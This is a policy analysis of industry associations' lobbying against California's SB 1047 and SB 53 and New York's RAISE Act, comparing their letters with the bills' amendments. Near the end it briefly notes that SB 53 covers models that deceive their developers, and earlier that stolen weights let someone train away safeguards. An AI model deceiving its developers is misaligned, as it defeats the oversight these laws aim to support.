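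The coalition's language also became less accurate as the bill changed. In the March text, the test was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a dangerous capability or came close to having one. Calling that a guarantee isn't much of an exaggeration. A later version required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this didn't mean full or practical certainty, as Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* when criticizing Andreessen Horowitz. In August Wiener replaced that standard with reasonable care. In September the coalition was still telling Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

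### Certifying a model before it exists

The objection that changed the bill most was about timing. The March version required a developer to consider, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that the finished model would have no hazardous capability. The coalition called this a catch-22, because a developer needed to train a model to test it but couldn't train it until tests had shown it was safe. Chamber of Progress made the same complaint, and added that the developer had to allow for modifications by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities.

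Amendments at the end of April turned the determination into an optional "limited duty exemption". The coalition replied in May that little had changed except the name, since the definition was nearly the same and a developer without the exemption had to meet the same requirements as one that couldn't make the earlier determination. This was a good point, but it undercut the coalition's claim that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. The catch-22 made the exemption useless, which was a much smaller problem, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it met the other requirements, such as being able to shut the model down.

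The Assembly committee's staff quoted the coalition's explanation at length and agreed that the exemption was confusing. The committee removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every covered model would now be subject to its duties. In the same set of amendments, the committee made outside audits compulsory and tightened the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from release, and the staff worried that this might only require them to try.

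Wiener amended the bill in August to address most of the remaining objections. The earlier version required developers to specify their tests before training. The amended bill still required a written testing procedure before training, but developers could wait until just before release to record the specific tests they had run. CalChamber acknowledged in its floor alert that the amendments had addressed the timing of training.

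### Shutdowns and cloud customers

In its early letters, the coalition treated the shutdown requirement mainly as a threat to open-weight models, because a developer that had to be able to turn off every copy of a model could never let anyone download one. Wiener said he had never intended this, but the text was less clear. It exempted models obtained under certain kinds of licence, and the coalition complained, with some justice, that the exemption was very hard to interpret.

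The June amendments limited the shutdown requirement to derivatives that the developer controlled, and the final text applied the same limit to the covered model itself. In August and September the coalition still used the phrase "kill switch", but it no longer argued that the requirement would prevent the release of open-weight models and instead attributed that danger to liability.

The coalition had stronger objections to the cloud rules, which required operators of large computing clusters to check on their biggest customers. In March and May it asked who counted as the operator, since one company may own the machines, another the software that runs them, and a third the portion in use. It also argued that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already directed federal agencies to work on similar customer checks, and that a second, slightly different set of rules could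 drive customers to cloud providers outside the United States.

Wiener answered that the checks would keep malicious actors from secretly obtaining this much computing power. Few customers would have faced the checks. The bill defined a computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A customer that rented an entire cluster of the minimum size and ran it nonstop at its theoretical maximum would have needed more than 11 days to reach 10^26 operations. Someone renting on that scale probably expects questions about identity and payment anyway. Working out what the customer intends is harder, and the coalition was right that a provider might have to look further into a client's business than either would like.

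In August, Wiener removed a related rule that would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. The final text also let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details to avoid collecting personal data. But the bill kept the customer checks and did not define what it meant to "operate" a cluster.

The coalition weakened its case here by quoting an old version of the bill. It told Newsom that operators would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". In June, the committee had proposed changing "deploy" to "train", and the final text uses "train". The difference matters because many more companies deploy models than train them.

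### Open-weight models, small firms and newcomers

The US Chamber's letter was short and mostly about small business. In it, the Chamber reported that nearly a third of California's small businesses used AI to increase their profits, and argued that open-weight models helped such firms compete with larger ones. It said small firms would lose these tools if developers had duties they could not meet for models that anyone could change. CalChamber similarly argued that start-ups, academics and independent laboratories would lose the chance to build on the most capable models.

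Wiener replied that almost no one who worked with open-weight models would have any duties under the bill. This was true, but it didn't address the concern that companies might stop releasing such models. The bill would have affected a bakery that uses a free model to write its advertising only if the company that trained the model decided that releasing the next one was too risky. The strength of the concern therefore depends on whether companies would have withheld models, and the US Chamber didn't estimate how many they might withhold. Every open-weight model below the bill's thresholds, including all those available when the associations wrote, would have remained as free to use as before.

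Some of the bill's critics in Congress viewed the August amendments more favorably than the associations did. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on 19 August that the changes added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's underlying design still had substantial problems.

Chamber of Progress had a different worry about competition. The March version of the bill exempted "derivative" models, those built from an existing model, from most of its requirements, but a newcomer that trained its own model from scratch would have faced all of them. The association predicted that this would lead to fewer new models and entrench the companies that had trained the first ones.

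This was a sensible reading of the March text, which also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so an efficient start-up might have fallen under the bill without spending heavily. Wiener responded by adding the $100 million cost threshold. The Assembly committee also closed a loophole for derivatives that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was exempt. By August the definition could cover a start-up only if it had the budget of a large laboratory.

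The joint letter raised a narrower problem with the new threshold. The bill measured costs by the average market price of cloud computing, but large customers negotiate discounts and special terms, so there may be no meaningful average. NetChoice and the other signatories thought this would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim". The final text largely addressed this objection by using the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost. The state could have changed the amount of computing power that brought a model under the bill, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

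### Whether the harms were real

Chamber of Progress wrote in March that the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about out-of-control machines. In the more measured joint letter in August, the signatories called the harms theoretical because no one had yet used a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) to cause mass casualties. They also quoted academic research that found language models couldn't learn independently or acquire new skills and so posed no existential threat.

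Wiener accepted part of this. He wrote in May that existing models didn't have the capabilities that concerned him, and that the next generation probably wouldn't either. He argued that some later generation might, and that developers should test for those capabilities. He also said he was interested only in what a model added to existing dangers. A search engine can already help someone make a simple bomb, for example, but it can't design a new biological weapon.

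The absence of past disasters is weak evidence against a bill about models that nobody had built. The research on independent learning doesn't address the main concern, which was that a person would use a model as a weapon, because the model wouldn't need goals of its own for that. A better objection is that the legislature couldn't know which precautions would work against dangers no one had observed, and might write the wrong ones into law. SIIA and CTA came closest to this objection when they wrote that the science of measuring such risks was in its infancy.

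The opponents also contradicted one another. Chamber of Progress considered dangerous models imaginary. CalChamber's coalition warned that the bill would stop Californians from developing the AI they needed to defend against dangerous models built elsewhere, which makes sense only if such models are a real prospect. In September CalChamber (2024) told Newsom both that the threats didn't appear imminent and that the bill would leave the state more vulnerable to them.

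The coalition also overstated the bill's reach when it wrote that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, without mentioning the conditions on human oversight and severity. Under the final text, a phishing campaign could have qualified, most obviously if a model committed the crime with little human oversight and caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

### Duplication of federal work

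The coalition argued from its first letter that the federal government should take the lead, and SIIA and CTA agreed in their own veto request. Biden's executive order required companies training the riskiest models to notify the federal government and share their safety test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was working on guidance through its AI Safety Institute. The coalition proposed that California wait for NIST to finish and then consider safety protocols based on its standards. The US Chamber called the bill premature for much the same reason.

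Supporters replied that the federal measures didn't do what the bill would do. Wiener argued that companies could abandon their voluntary commitments to the White House when their leaders changed or competition grew, and he wanted to put similar promises into law. An executive order is binding while it lasts, but the next president can revoke it. Wiener said he would welcome a federal statute, which would probably override his bill, and under the final text federal law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. The bill also required developers to consider NIST's guidance, but it didn't require them to follow it.

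The timing of that guidance caused problems for both parts of the associations' argument. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who had criticised the bill, points out that NIST had released detailed recommendations in July 2024. CalChamber cited the July draft in its floor alert as proof that the federal government was acting. A week later, SIIA and CTA wrote that standards for measuring the risks of misuse did not exist. These views are compatible, since a draft may be useful as voluntary advice but too immature to support penalties, and the associations would have done better to make that argument explicitly.

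Companies that operate nationally have reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and no amendment to a California bill could have given them that. On this point the associations and Wiener disagreed more about politics than about the bill's text. He didn't expect Congress to act, while the associations thought the executive branch had already acted.

### What the August amendments answered and what they left

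Wiener announced his last major changes on 15 August, as the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) had written to the committee's chair in July, offering to support the bill if it changed, and Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that lawmakers had accepted amendments from Anthropic and others. Several of the changes also met demands the associations had been making since March.

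The coalition had objected to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received developers' safety documents, set standards and overseen auditors. It thought the office's powers were too broad and that the office might not keep trade secrets safe. The amendments removed the division from the bill and moved its three most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements. The coalition had treated this penalty as a threat to prosecute honest developers, while Wiener insisted that it applied only to deliberate lies. The amended bill let the attorney general seek civil penalties from a developer only if there was harm or an imminent threat, and it no longer listed deleting a model among the remedies a court could order.

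Incident reporting also became less of a burden. In March the coalition had argued that developers of open-weight models would need to monitor everyone who used the models, because the bill required developers to report any "unsafe" behaviour and didn't define "unsafe". The final text tied incidents to a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm. It also required developers to report on only the derivatives they controlled.

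The bill still contained the cloud rules and the release ban, which the coalition opposed, and punitive damages, which it had singled out in May. The coalition also still objected to defining covered models by computing power and cost, because a small model could be dangerous and a large one harmless. Wiener had said in July that he understood this concern, and his answer was to let the state adjust the computing threshold from 2027. That would have helped as technology changed, but the bill still would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

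The amendments scaled back CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that Chamber of Progress, an opponent of the bill, had praised in its March letter. The final text only set up a group to design the cluster, and only if the legislature provided the money. The joint letter's signatories complained that the bill would now do nothing to advance California's lead in AI.

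CalChamber's coalition told Newsom that the amendments made only marginal changes and that no amount of clarification could fix a bill that was "broken at its core", though it was willing to consider a different bill the next year. It also adapted some of its earlier complaints. In May it had warned that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, citing both the new division and lost tax revenue. By September the bill no longer included the division, and the coalition gave the same figure for lost tax revenue alone.

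The coalition also changed the order of its objections. In March it began its detailed criticism with vague definitions and the impossibility of certifying an untrained model, and addressed misuse by outsiders later. In August and September it listed liability first among the "core concerns" it said remained, then the cloud and shutdown rules, then vagueness.

By the time they asked for a veto, the associations had almost stopped objecting to disclosure. The August amendments had just added a duty to publish safety protocols and audit reports, which developers would previously have sent only to the state. None of the associations objected to this duty in their veto requests, or to the compliance statements, incident reports or whistleblower protections. CalChamber's coalition focused its request to Newsom on liability, control over models and customers, and the case for leaving the subject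 to the federal government. This doesn't prove that the associations would have accepted the disclosure duties and whistleblower protections in a separate bill, since anyone asking a governor for a veto leads with the strongest complaints.

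## From outright to conditional opposition on SB 53

When CalChamber's coalition asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, it told him it would consider a different bill the next year. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA had opposed SB 1047 outright, but they registered as "oppose unless amended" on the next year's bill, SB 53. So did the Insights Association, which represents market researchers and had signed the coalition's first letter against SB 1047. Several other associations still opposed SB 53 outright.

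### How the associations divided

For a hearing on 16 July 2025, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed two outright opponents, Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and the four conditional ones. By 11 September, when the committee heard the bill again, BSA, CTA and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined the outright opponents, and the four conditional opponents had not changed their positions. SB 53 gained outright opponents while Wiener was narrowing it. Timing may be part of the reason, since the July hearing came only eight days after major amendments and some associations had probably not yet sent letters.

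BSA moved in the opposite direction from CalChamber. In June 2024 its position on SB 1047, a much stricter bill, was "oppose unless amended", and a year later it opposed SB 53 outright. So an association's position doesn't depend only on how strict the bill is. In its letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 21 August, the Business Software Alliance (2025) listed OpenAI and Microsoft among its members, but not Google, Amazon, Meta or Anthropic.

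The US Chamber of Commerce has no recorded position on SB 53 in either of the committee's lists. This absence is not evidence of support, opposition or indifference.

### What the conditional opponents asked for

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet set out their conditions in a letter of 12 July and a shorter one in September, and committee staff quoted both at length. In July the associations wrote that they expected amendments could resolve their objections. They wrote the September letter after Wiener's last amendments, so it better shows what they still wanted.

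They wanted SB 53 to cover any model with dangerous capabilities, whatever the size of its developer. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model, and quoted Newsom's researchers, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. They also told Wiener, incorrectly, that the bill now applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still had some basic duties.

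The three associations also asked Wiener to make clear that a developer has no duties for a model once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified it. This was a milder form of their main argument against SB 1047. In July they objected in particular to having to report incidents that involved other companies' systems, which the original developer doesn't control and may know little about. SB 53 reduces this problem by starting the reporting deadline on the day the developer discovers the incident. But the bill doesn't specify whether an incident with a modified copy counts as the original developer's, so the associations had good reason to ask for clarification.

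On trade secrets, the associations had complained in July that developers would have to describe their safety and security practices "in specific detail". They compared this to a bank posting its camera locations and guards' routines online. By September Wiener had removed that phrase, and the associations thanked him. They then objected to a new requirement to send the state a summary of the risks from internally used models every three months, warning that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. They didn't mention that the bill let developers propose another reasonable schedule and allowed only state staff who needed the information to see it. They also wanted developers to be able to redact confidential information without publishing a reason for each redaction.

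The associations thought Wiener should not change whistleblower law. They argued that state and federal law already protected employees who reported unsafe working conditions or breaches of the law, and that a special rule for one industry would set a bad precedent. But they acknowledged that existing law mostly protects reports of illegal acts. Newsom's researchers had identified this gap, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Special rules for single industries are also common. The San Francisco Public Press found them in federal law for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and in California law for health care. The associations had a better argument about research, where engineers may honestly disagree over whether an experiment poses a "specific and substantial danger".

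Their last demands concerned enforcement. They considered a fine of up to $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted the attorney general to pursue only material failures. They also wanted a more flexible deadline for incident reports, because a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. The September text already let developers amend a report, which addresses most of this concern. Finally, they asked for a right to cure, which would give a company at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state penalised it.

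### Why BSA and Chamber of Progress went further

BSA shared many of the coalition's complaints, but it also objected to the bill's basic design. It wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the models, since people may use the same model to support a hospital or suggest a recipe, and it would have preferred a single national law. Wiener could hardly have met these objections without writing a different bill, so it made sense for BSA to oppose the bill outright.

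However, the coalition's demand to replace the size threshold with a test of risk was nearly as fundamental. The choice between "oppose" and "oppose unless amended" was probably partly tactical, since a group that asks for amendments gives the bill's author a reason to keep talking to it.

BSA also argued most fully of the associations against independent audits, which the July version would have required every year from 2030. It wrote that companies had few ways to identify a competent auditor and that auditors had no common standards to apply. Committee staff had expected this argument and had delayed the audits to give the auditing industry time to develop. Auditors would have checked whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell, which requires less agreement on standards than deciding whether a model is safe.

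BSA overstated another of its complaints about audits when it wrote that the bill offered no protection for trade secrets in the summary an auditor would send to the attorney general. The July text exempted these summaries from California's public records law and barred the attorney general from revealing trade secrets in published reports.

BSA had a stronger case on incident reporting. It gave the example of an employee who briefly gets access to a model's weights because of a clerical error and changes nothing. The July text treated any unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident, so the developer would have had to report this to the state.

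Chamber of Progress argued that developers would have to plan for speculative misuse, that the paperwork would burden start-ups, and that published reports would help both competitors and attackers. Its letter was less careful than BSA's. It criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the bill then in print had no such threshold and counted computing operations instead. The group may have been working from an older draft. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, reprinted the criticism without comment.

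### Matching the requests to the amendments

The best-known changes to SB 53 came in September, when Wiener dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. When the coalition wrote on 12 July, the bill's text, dated 8 July, had no audits, no revenue threshold and a blank for the size of the penalty. The committee added the audits, the $10 million maximum and the $100 million threshold four days later. It also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that defined a catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. The September amendments therefore partly reversed the committee's July changes.

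Some of the changes came before 5 September. The 2 September version already had the $500 million threshold, and staff no longer mentioned audits in their analysis of it.

The table compares the main requests in the letters that staff printed, and in BSA's letter, with the text of 5 September.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models by risk, not developer size | Coalition | Refused; the revenue threshold rose, though smaller frontier developers got some basic duties |
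| Remove the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Coalition | Met |
| Narrow and simplify the definitions of risk | Coalition, BSA, Chamber of Progress | Mostly met |
| Exclude models that others have modified | Coalition | Refused |
| Require less detail in published documents | Coalition, BSA, Chamber of Progress | Mostly met |
| Drop the duty to explain redactions | Coalition | Refused |
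| Drop independent audits | BSA | Met |
| Punish false statements only if intentional | Coalition | Partly met; statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |
| Stop defining contractors as employees | Coalition | Met, by removing their protection altogether |
| Loosen the 15-day reporting deadline | Coalition, BSA | Refused, but developers may amend reports |
| Allow 60 days to cure violations | Coalition | Refused, and an existing 30-day period disappeared |

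The amendments match the coalition's requests most closely in the definition of catastrophic risk. In July the coalition objected that the definition covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and that a model which merely helped with a cyberattack could count as dangerous. It asked Wiener to exclude publicly available information and cases where the model made no material contribution. By September he had removed the wording about schemes and assistance with cyberattacks and added exclusions similar to the two it had requested. The coalition also wanted to exclude blackmail and theft by deception, but the bill still covers extortion and theft by false pretence if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight.

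Wiener also largely met the coalition's request that developers be able to rely on documents they already publish. Under the September text, a developer can put the required information in a model card or system card, the technical document that companies often release with a new model.

The cut in the largest penalty was less generous to developers than it sounds. In July the committee had set penalties according to how serious a violation was and whether the developer knew about it:

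- For an unknowing violation that created no serious danger, such as publishing a report late, the maximum was $10,000. The developer had 30 days to fix a first violation of this kind and then owed nothing.
- For a knowing violation without serious danger, or an unknowing one that created such danger, the maximum was $100,000.
- For a knowing violation that created serious danger, it was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that.

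The September text replaced these levels with a single maximum of $1 million for large frontier developers, with the amount depending on severity. This lowered the maximum only for a developer that knowingly created serious danger more than once. For a late report, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million. A court would probably set a much smaller fine for a harmless delay, but the law no longer requires one. The coalition was therefore worse off on penalties and the right to cure in September than in July, even though committee staff listed the lower maximum among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

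The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company. The September version requires them only to send the state confidential summaries. None of the associations had singled out these assessments in the letters that staff printed, though all had warned against publishing too much. The coalition then complained about how often developers would have to send the summaries.

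### What the bill's supporters lost

Besides the audits, supporters of the bill lost a requirement in the July text that developers report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that this mattered because someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. In September, Wiener added the condition that someone be killed or injured, so a warning would come when it was much less useful. The condition also dealt with BSA's example of the clerical error, but Wiener could have excluded harmless accidents without excluding theft.

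Developers would also have had to report when a model first crossed one of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They would have had to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled, how much access outside evaluators had before release, and what limits they had placed on those evaluators. The final text does not specifically require any of these disclosures, and developers need only summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

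Wiener narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections further than the coalition had asked in its July letter. The coalition had objected to calling contractors "employees" because this might cause confusion over their legal status, and it suggested a new term, "covered person", to include both groups. Wiener instead removed contractors from the protections and limited them to employees who work on safety risks.

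The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had both backed early drafts and regretted these changes. SB 53 still protects covered employees before anyone has been hurt, if they report a violation of the law's disclosure rules or have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that it generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. But the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, so an employee who is worried about a smaller accident may have no protection under SB 53.

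### Who was responsible for the changes

A match between a letter and an amendment doesn't show that the letter caused the amendment. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions about the changes. He said Wiener had held talks with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. TechNet therefore had a chance to argue for the coalition's requests in private, but so did others with similar concerns.

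The newspaper also asked Wiener's office who had requested particular edits, and a spokesperson said the office could not answer. The San Francisco Public Press later reported that the Senate Rules Committee had responded to a records request by releasing letters sent to other committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff.

The most direct evidence about any single change concerns the bill's whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm to their reputations and trade secrets if too many people could claim protection. Gandhi thought some of this concern was legitimate. This is evidence of pressure from companies, but not from any particular association.

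Some changes don't match any request in the letters that staff printed. One bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and another clarifies that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage. These changes may have been requested in other letters or raised in a meeting. The surviving requests from CalChamber's coalition and BSA are therefore not enough to credit the coalition with the amendments or BSA with the end of the audits.

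### Veto requests and reactions to the signing

Lima-Strong reports that CCIA joined Chamber of Progress in requesting a veto. Shortly before, CCIA had thanked Wiener for improving the bill, though he had refused several of the amendments it wanted. The committee's lists end on 11 September, before the bill reached Newsom, so they can't show whether CalChamber, TechNet and the Insights Association also asked for a veto.

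OpenAI wrote to Newsom separately, asking that California treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. SB 53 partly does this for incident reporting, because the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's. It doesn't do the same for international frameworks.

The day after Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported that industry reactions were mostly negative. Anthropic was the only company the paper found publicly supporting SB 53, and Google had taken no public position. Supporters disagreed about how much the law had achieved. Woodside said its disclosure requirements would generate evidence for better regulation later. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if California never passed another AI safety law, SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough".

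A year later, on 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and requires auditors to register from 2029. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate who may carry out audits but don't restore the requirement for frontier developers to be audited.

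BSA had earlier complained about the lack of auditing standards, but it opposed both new laws, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, which BSA had listed as a member the year before, supported both laws.

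## Opposition to New York's RAISE Act, before and after its rewriting

In May 2025, CCIA joined a coalition letter opposing the RAISE Act outright, and in June it asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. Neither document listed amendments that would have changed its position. CCIA was more accommodating in California, where it told legislators in July that amendments could resolve its objections to SB 53. The RAISE Act still changed a great deal, partly in the legislature before the vote but mostly in Hochul's office afterwards.

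### The May letter and the June amendments

Eight organisations signed the coalition letter, which they sent to the majority and minority leaders of both houses on 12 May. R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists them as Chamber of Progress, CCIA, SIIA, BSA, NetChoice, Engine, R Street and TechFreedom. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also signed, in a personal capacity. Five of the eight had signed the joint letter of August 2024 asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

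TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce did not sign, and it is unclear what position, if any, either took on the bill in 2025. Not signing is weak evidence that they were neutral, because Tech:NYC didn't sign either and publicly criticised the bill a month later.

The signatories objected above all to rules that applied before a developer could release a model. They singled out the annual independent audits and warned that the bill might also require approval for a new model or a significant update. They thought such rules would hurt newcomers most, and pointed out that New York had more than 2,000 AI start-ups. The version they cited, the New York State Senate's text of March 2025, did require the audits, but it did not require approval. Developers had to judge for themselves whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. Few of the start-ups would have had any duties, since the bill covered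 only developers that had spent, or were about to spend, more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

The signatories also complained that the bill tied fines to a company's spending on computing power and to its headcount. They were right about computing power, since the maximum fine was 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, rising to 15 percent for later violations. On headcount, they seem to have misread a clause that allowed up to $10,000 for each employee who suffered retaliation, payable to that employee.

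Two of the signatories' shorter objections were stronger. The March text exempted universities doing academic research, and the signatories asked why a dangerous model should be any safer in a university's hands. They also noted that the bill was not limited to companies with a connection to New York.

Legislators amended the bill twice in June, and the version they passed, New York State Senate bill 6953-B, no longer contained several provisions that the coalition had attacked, including the audits. A new clause limited the bill to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, though this would still have covered a Californian company whose model New Yorkers could use. Fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million replaced the percentages. The maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $2 billion on computing,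 but rose from about $5 million to $10 million for one that had spent just over $100 million.

Legislators kept the university exemption and the ban on releasing dangerous models. They dropped the bill's whistleblower protections, although the signatories had not asked them to.

### Responsibility for other people's uses

On 17 June, five days after the Senate vote, CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA (2025) argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what third parties did with their tools, even when the developers had no control over it, and would remove the legal protections that developers use to manage this risk. It said that developers of open-weight models would suffer most, because they can't oversee every user, and that many would close their projects or leave the state.

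The complaint about legal protections appears to describe the March text, which voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability under the act or shifted it to users. Licences for open-weight models often contain disclaimers, so the objection made sense in March, but the bill that Hochul received did not contain the clause. The passed bill also let a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. CCIA warned of lawsuits over things that developers "did not cause or intend". If it meant new claims by victims, it was wrong, because the bill ruled out private lawsuits under the act. Victims suing under ordinary tort law might still have cited a breach of the act as evidence of carelessness.

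The claim about control is partly true. In March, the bill attributed an outsider's harm to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Almost any capable model might meet that test. The passed text was much stricter about when a developer was responsible. Among other conditions, the harm had to be foreseeable and the developer had to have had a reasonable chance of preventing it. However, a company that publishes a model's weights still controls the design and the decision to publish. The bill would have made the company answer for those choices, and the company's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether people could misuse or modify the model. CCIA could fairly object to this. But the bill offered no damages and capped the penalties, so "sweeping liability rules" was a poor description of it.

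NetChoice sent its own veto request on the same day. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. The coalition had used a similar comparison in May. But courts do hold carmakers liable when a defective design makes a foreseeable crash worse than it had to be, and the passed bill had a similar test for harm caused by outsiders. Gounardes said in City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that the bill was "like putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini".

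NetChoice had a stronger point about vagueness. The bill required developers to prevent "unreasonable risk" and describe "reasonable protections", but no regulator had said what either meant for a frontier model. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society, who was not lobbying against the bill, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". But NetChoice also listed "reasonably foreseeable" among the vague duties. In the passed text, this phrase was one of the conditions that limited a developer's responsibility for the actions of outsiders, so deleting it would have left developers worse off.

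The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, had read the amended test more closely. In a 10 June letter to legislative leaders, it called foreseeability and preventability untested concepts and predicted that companies would stop releasing large open-weight models in New York rather than wait for a court to explain them (AI Alliance, 2025). It also thought providers might forbid New York companies to use free models. Like the US Chamber's similar warning about SB 1047, the letter contains no estimate of how many companies would do so.

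### The argument that disclosure is compelled speech

NetChoice also raised a First Amendment objection, which no change to the liability provisions could have resolved. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them, and Hedger told Hochul that the bill's disclosure duties raised this problem. He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, NetChoice's challenge to a California law on children's use of online services. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that the law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the harm their services might do. Hedger argued that a duty to describe how a company will "reduce the risk of critical harm" does the same thing.

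This objection is to transparency itself, so it matters for any comparison between disclosure and liability. An association that only wanted to avoid paying for harm would have no reason to raise it. If courts accepted the argument in full, they would also have to strike down much of SB 53, which requires developers to write about the catastrophic risks of their products. A bill that made careless developers pay damages would be less vulnerable to this objection because it wouldn't require them to publish anything.

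The usual reply is that governments may require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts are lenient toward rules that compel purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, if the rules aren't unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court for New York took this approach in 2009 when it upheld New York City's rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. That court also isn't bound by Ninth Circuit decisions. Defenders of the RAISE Act could add that the California law pressured companies to restrict lawful speech because it dealt with what children might see online, and that a plan to keep a model from helping someone build a nerve agent raises less concern of that kind.

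The reply works better for duties to report facts, such as the date of an incident or the result of a test, than for duties to judge whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Experts disagree about that judgement, so a court might not consider it "uncontroversial". NetChoice could also answer that a language model produces text, so a plan to limit its output is a plan to limit speech. The objection is probably too weak to defeat incident reporting, but it could seriously threaten rules that require a company to publish its own view of how dangerous its product is.

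Other opponents attacked the disclosure duties on practical grounds. The AI Alliance called the safety protocol "busy work" that would distract developers from managing risks. In May, the coalition had warned that companies would spend time on checklists and fixed documentation that technical progress might soon make pointless. The associations had hardly mentioned disclosure when they asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, but some of them objected to it in New York, where the bill had no damages clause to oppose.

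### Hochul's replacement text

New York's legislature passed the bill in June, but Hochul did not have to act on it until December. Andrews explains that a New York governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, starting only when she has asked for it. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) noted on 23 June that Hochul might use the time to negotiate changes in exchange for her signature.

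In a statement on 18 June, Tech:NYC (2025) said that the RAISE Act and several other new bills were well-intentioned but would "squander" New York's position as a leader in AI. It predicted heavy compliance burdens, especially for start-ups and smaller companies, and said that the bills would keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest technology. This last prediction was a weak criticism of the RAISE Act, because the bill placed no duties on a bank or hospital that merely used someone else's model. Tech:NYC did not explicitly ask for a veto, and it said that it supported balanced regulation and wanted to work with policymakers, which left it room to negotiate.

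After Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, opponents in New York could ask for a complete alternative that another large state had already enacted, rather than just a veto or particular amendments. Chamber of Progress still wanted a veto, and told Hochul that the bill lacked a clear policy rationale, as the coalition had in May. Tech:NYC asked for the California text. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that similar frameworks in both states would in effect create a national standard.

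Hochul's office sent legislators its proposal on 9 December. According to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the proposal replaced the entire bill with the language of SB 53, with minimal changes. It removed the release ban and the rule on distilled models, which the sponsors had meant for companies such as DeepSeek, and added California's revenue test, 15-day reporting deadline and $1 million maximum fine.

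Some accounts made the proposal sound even weaker than it was. Lapowsky and City & State both wrote that developers would have to report incidents only after harm had occurred, but SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers applies before anyone is hurt. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) quoted a source who said the requirement to report security incidents had disappeared, although the article also described incident reporting as part of the California law.

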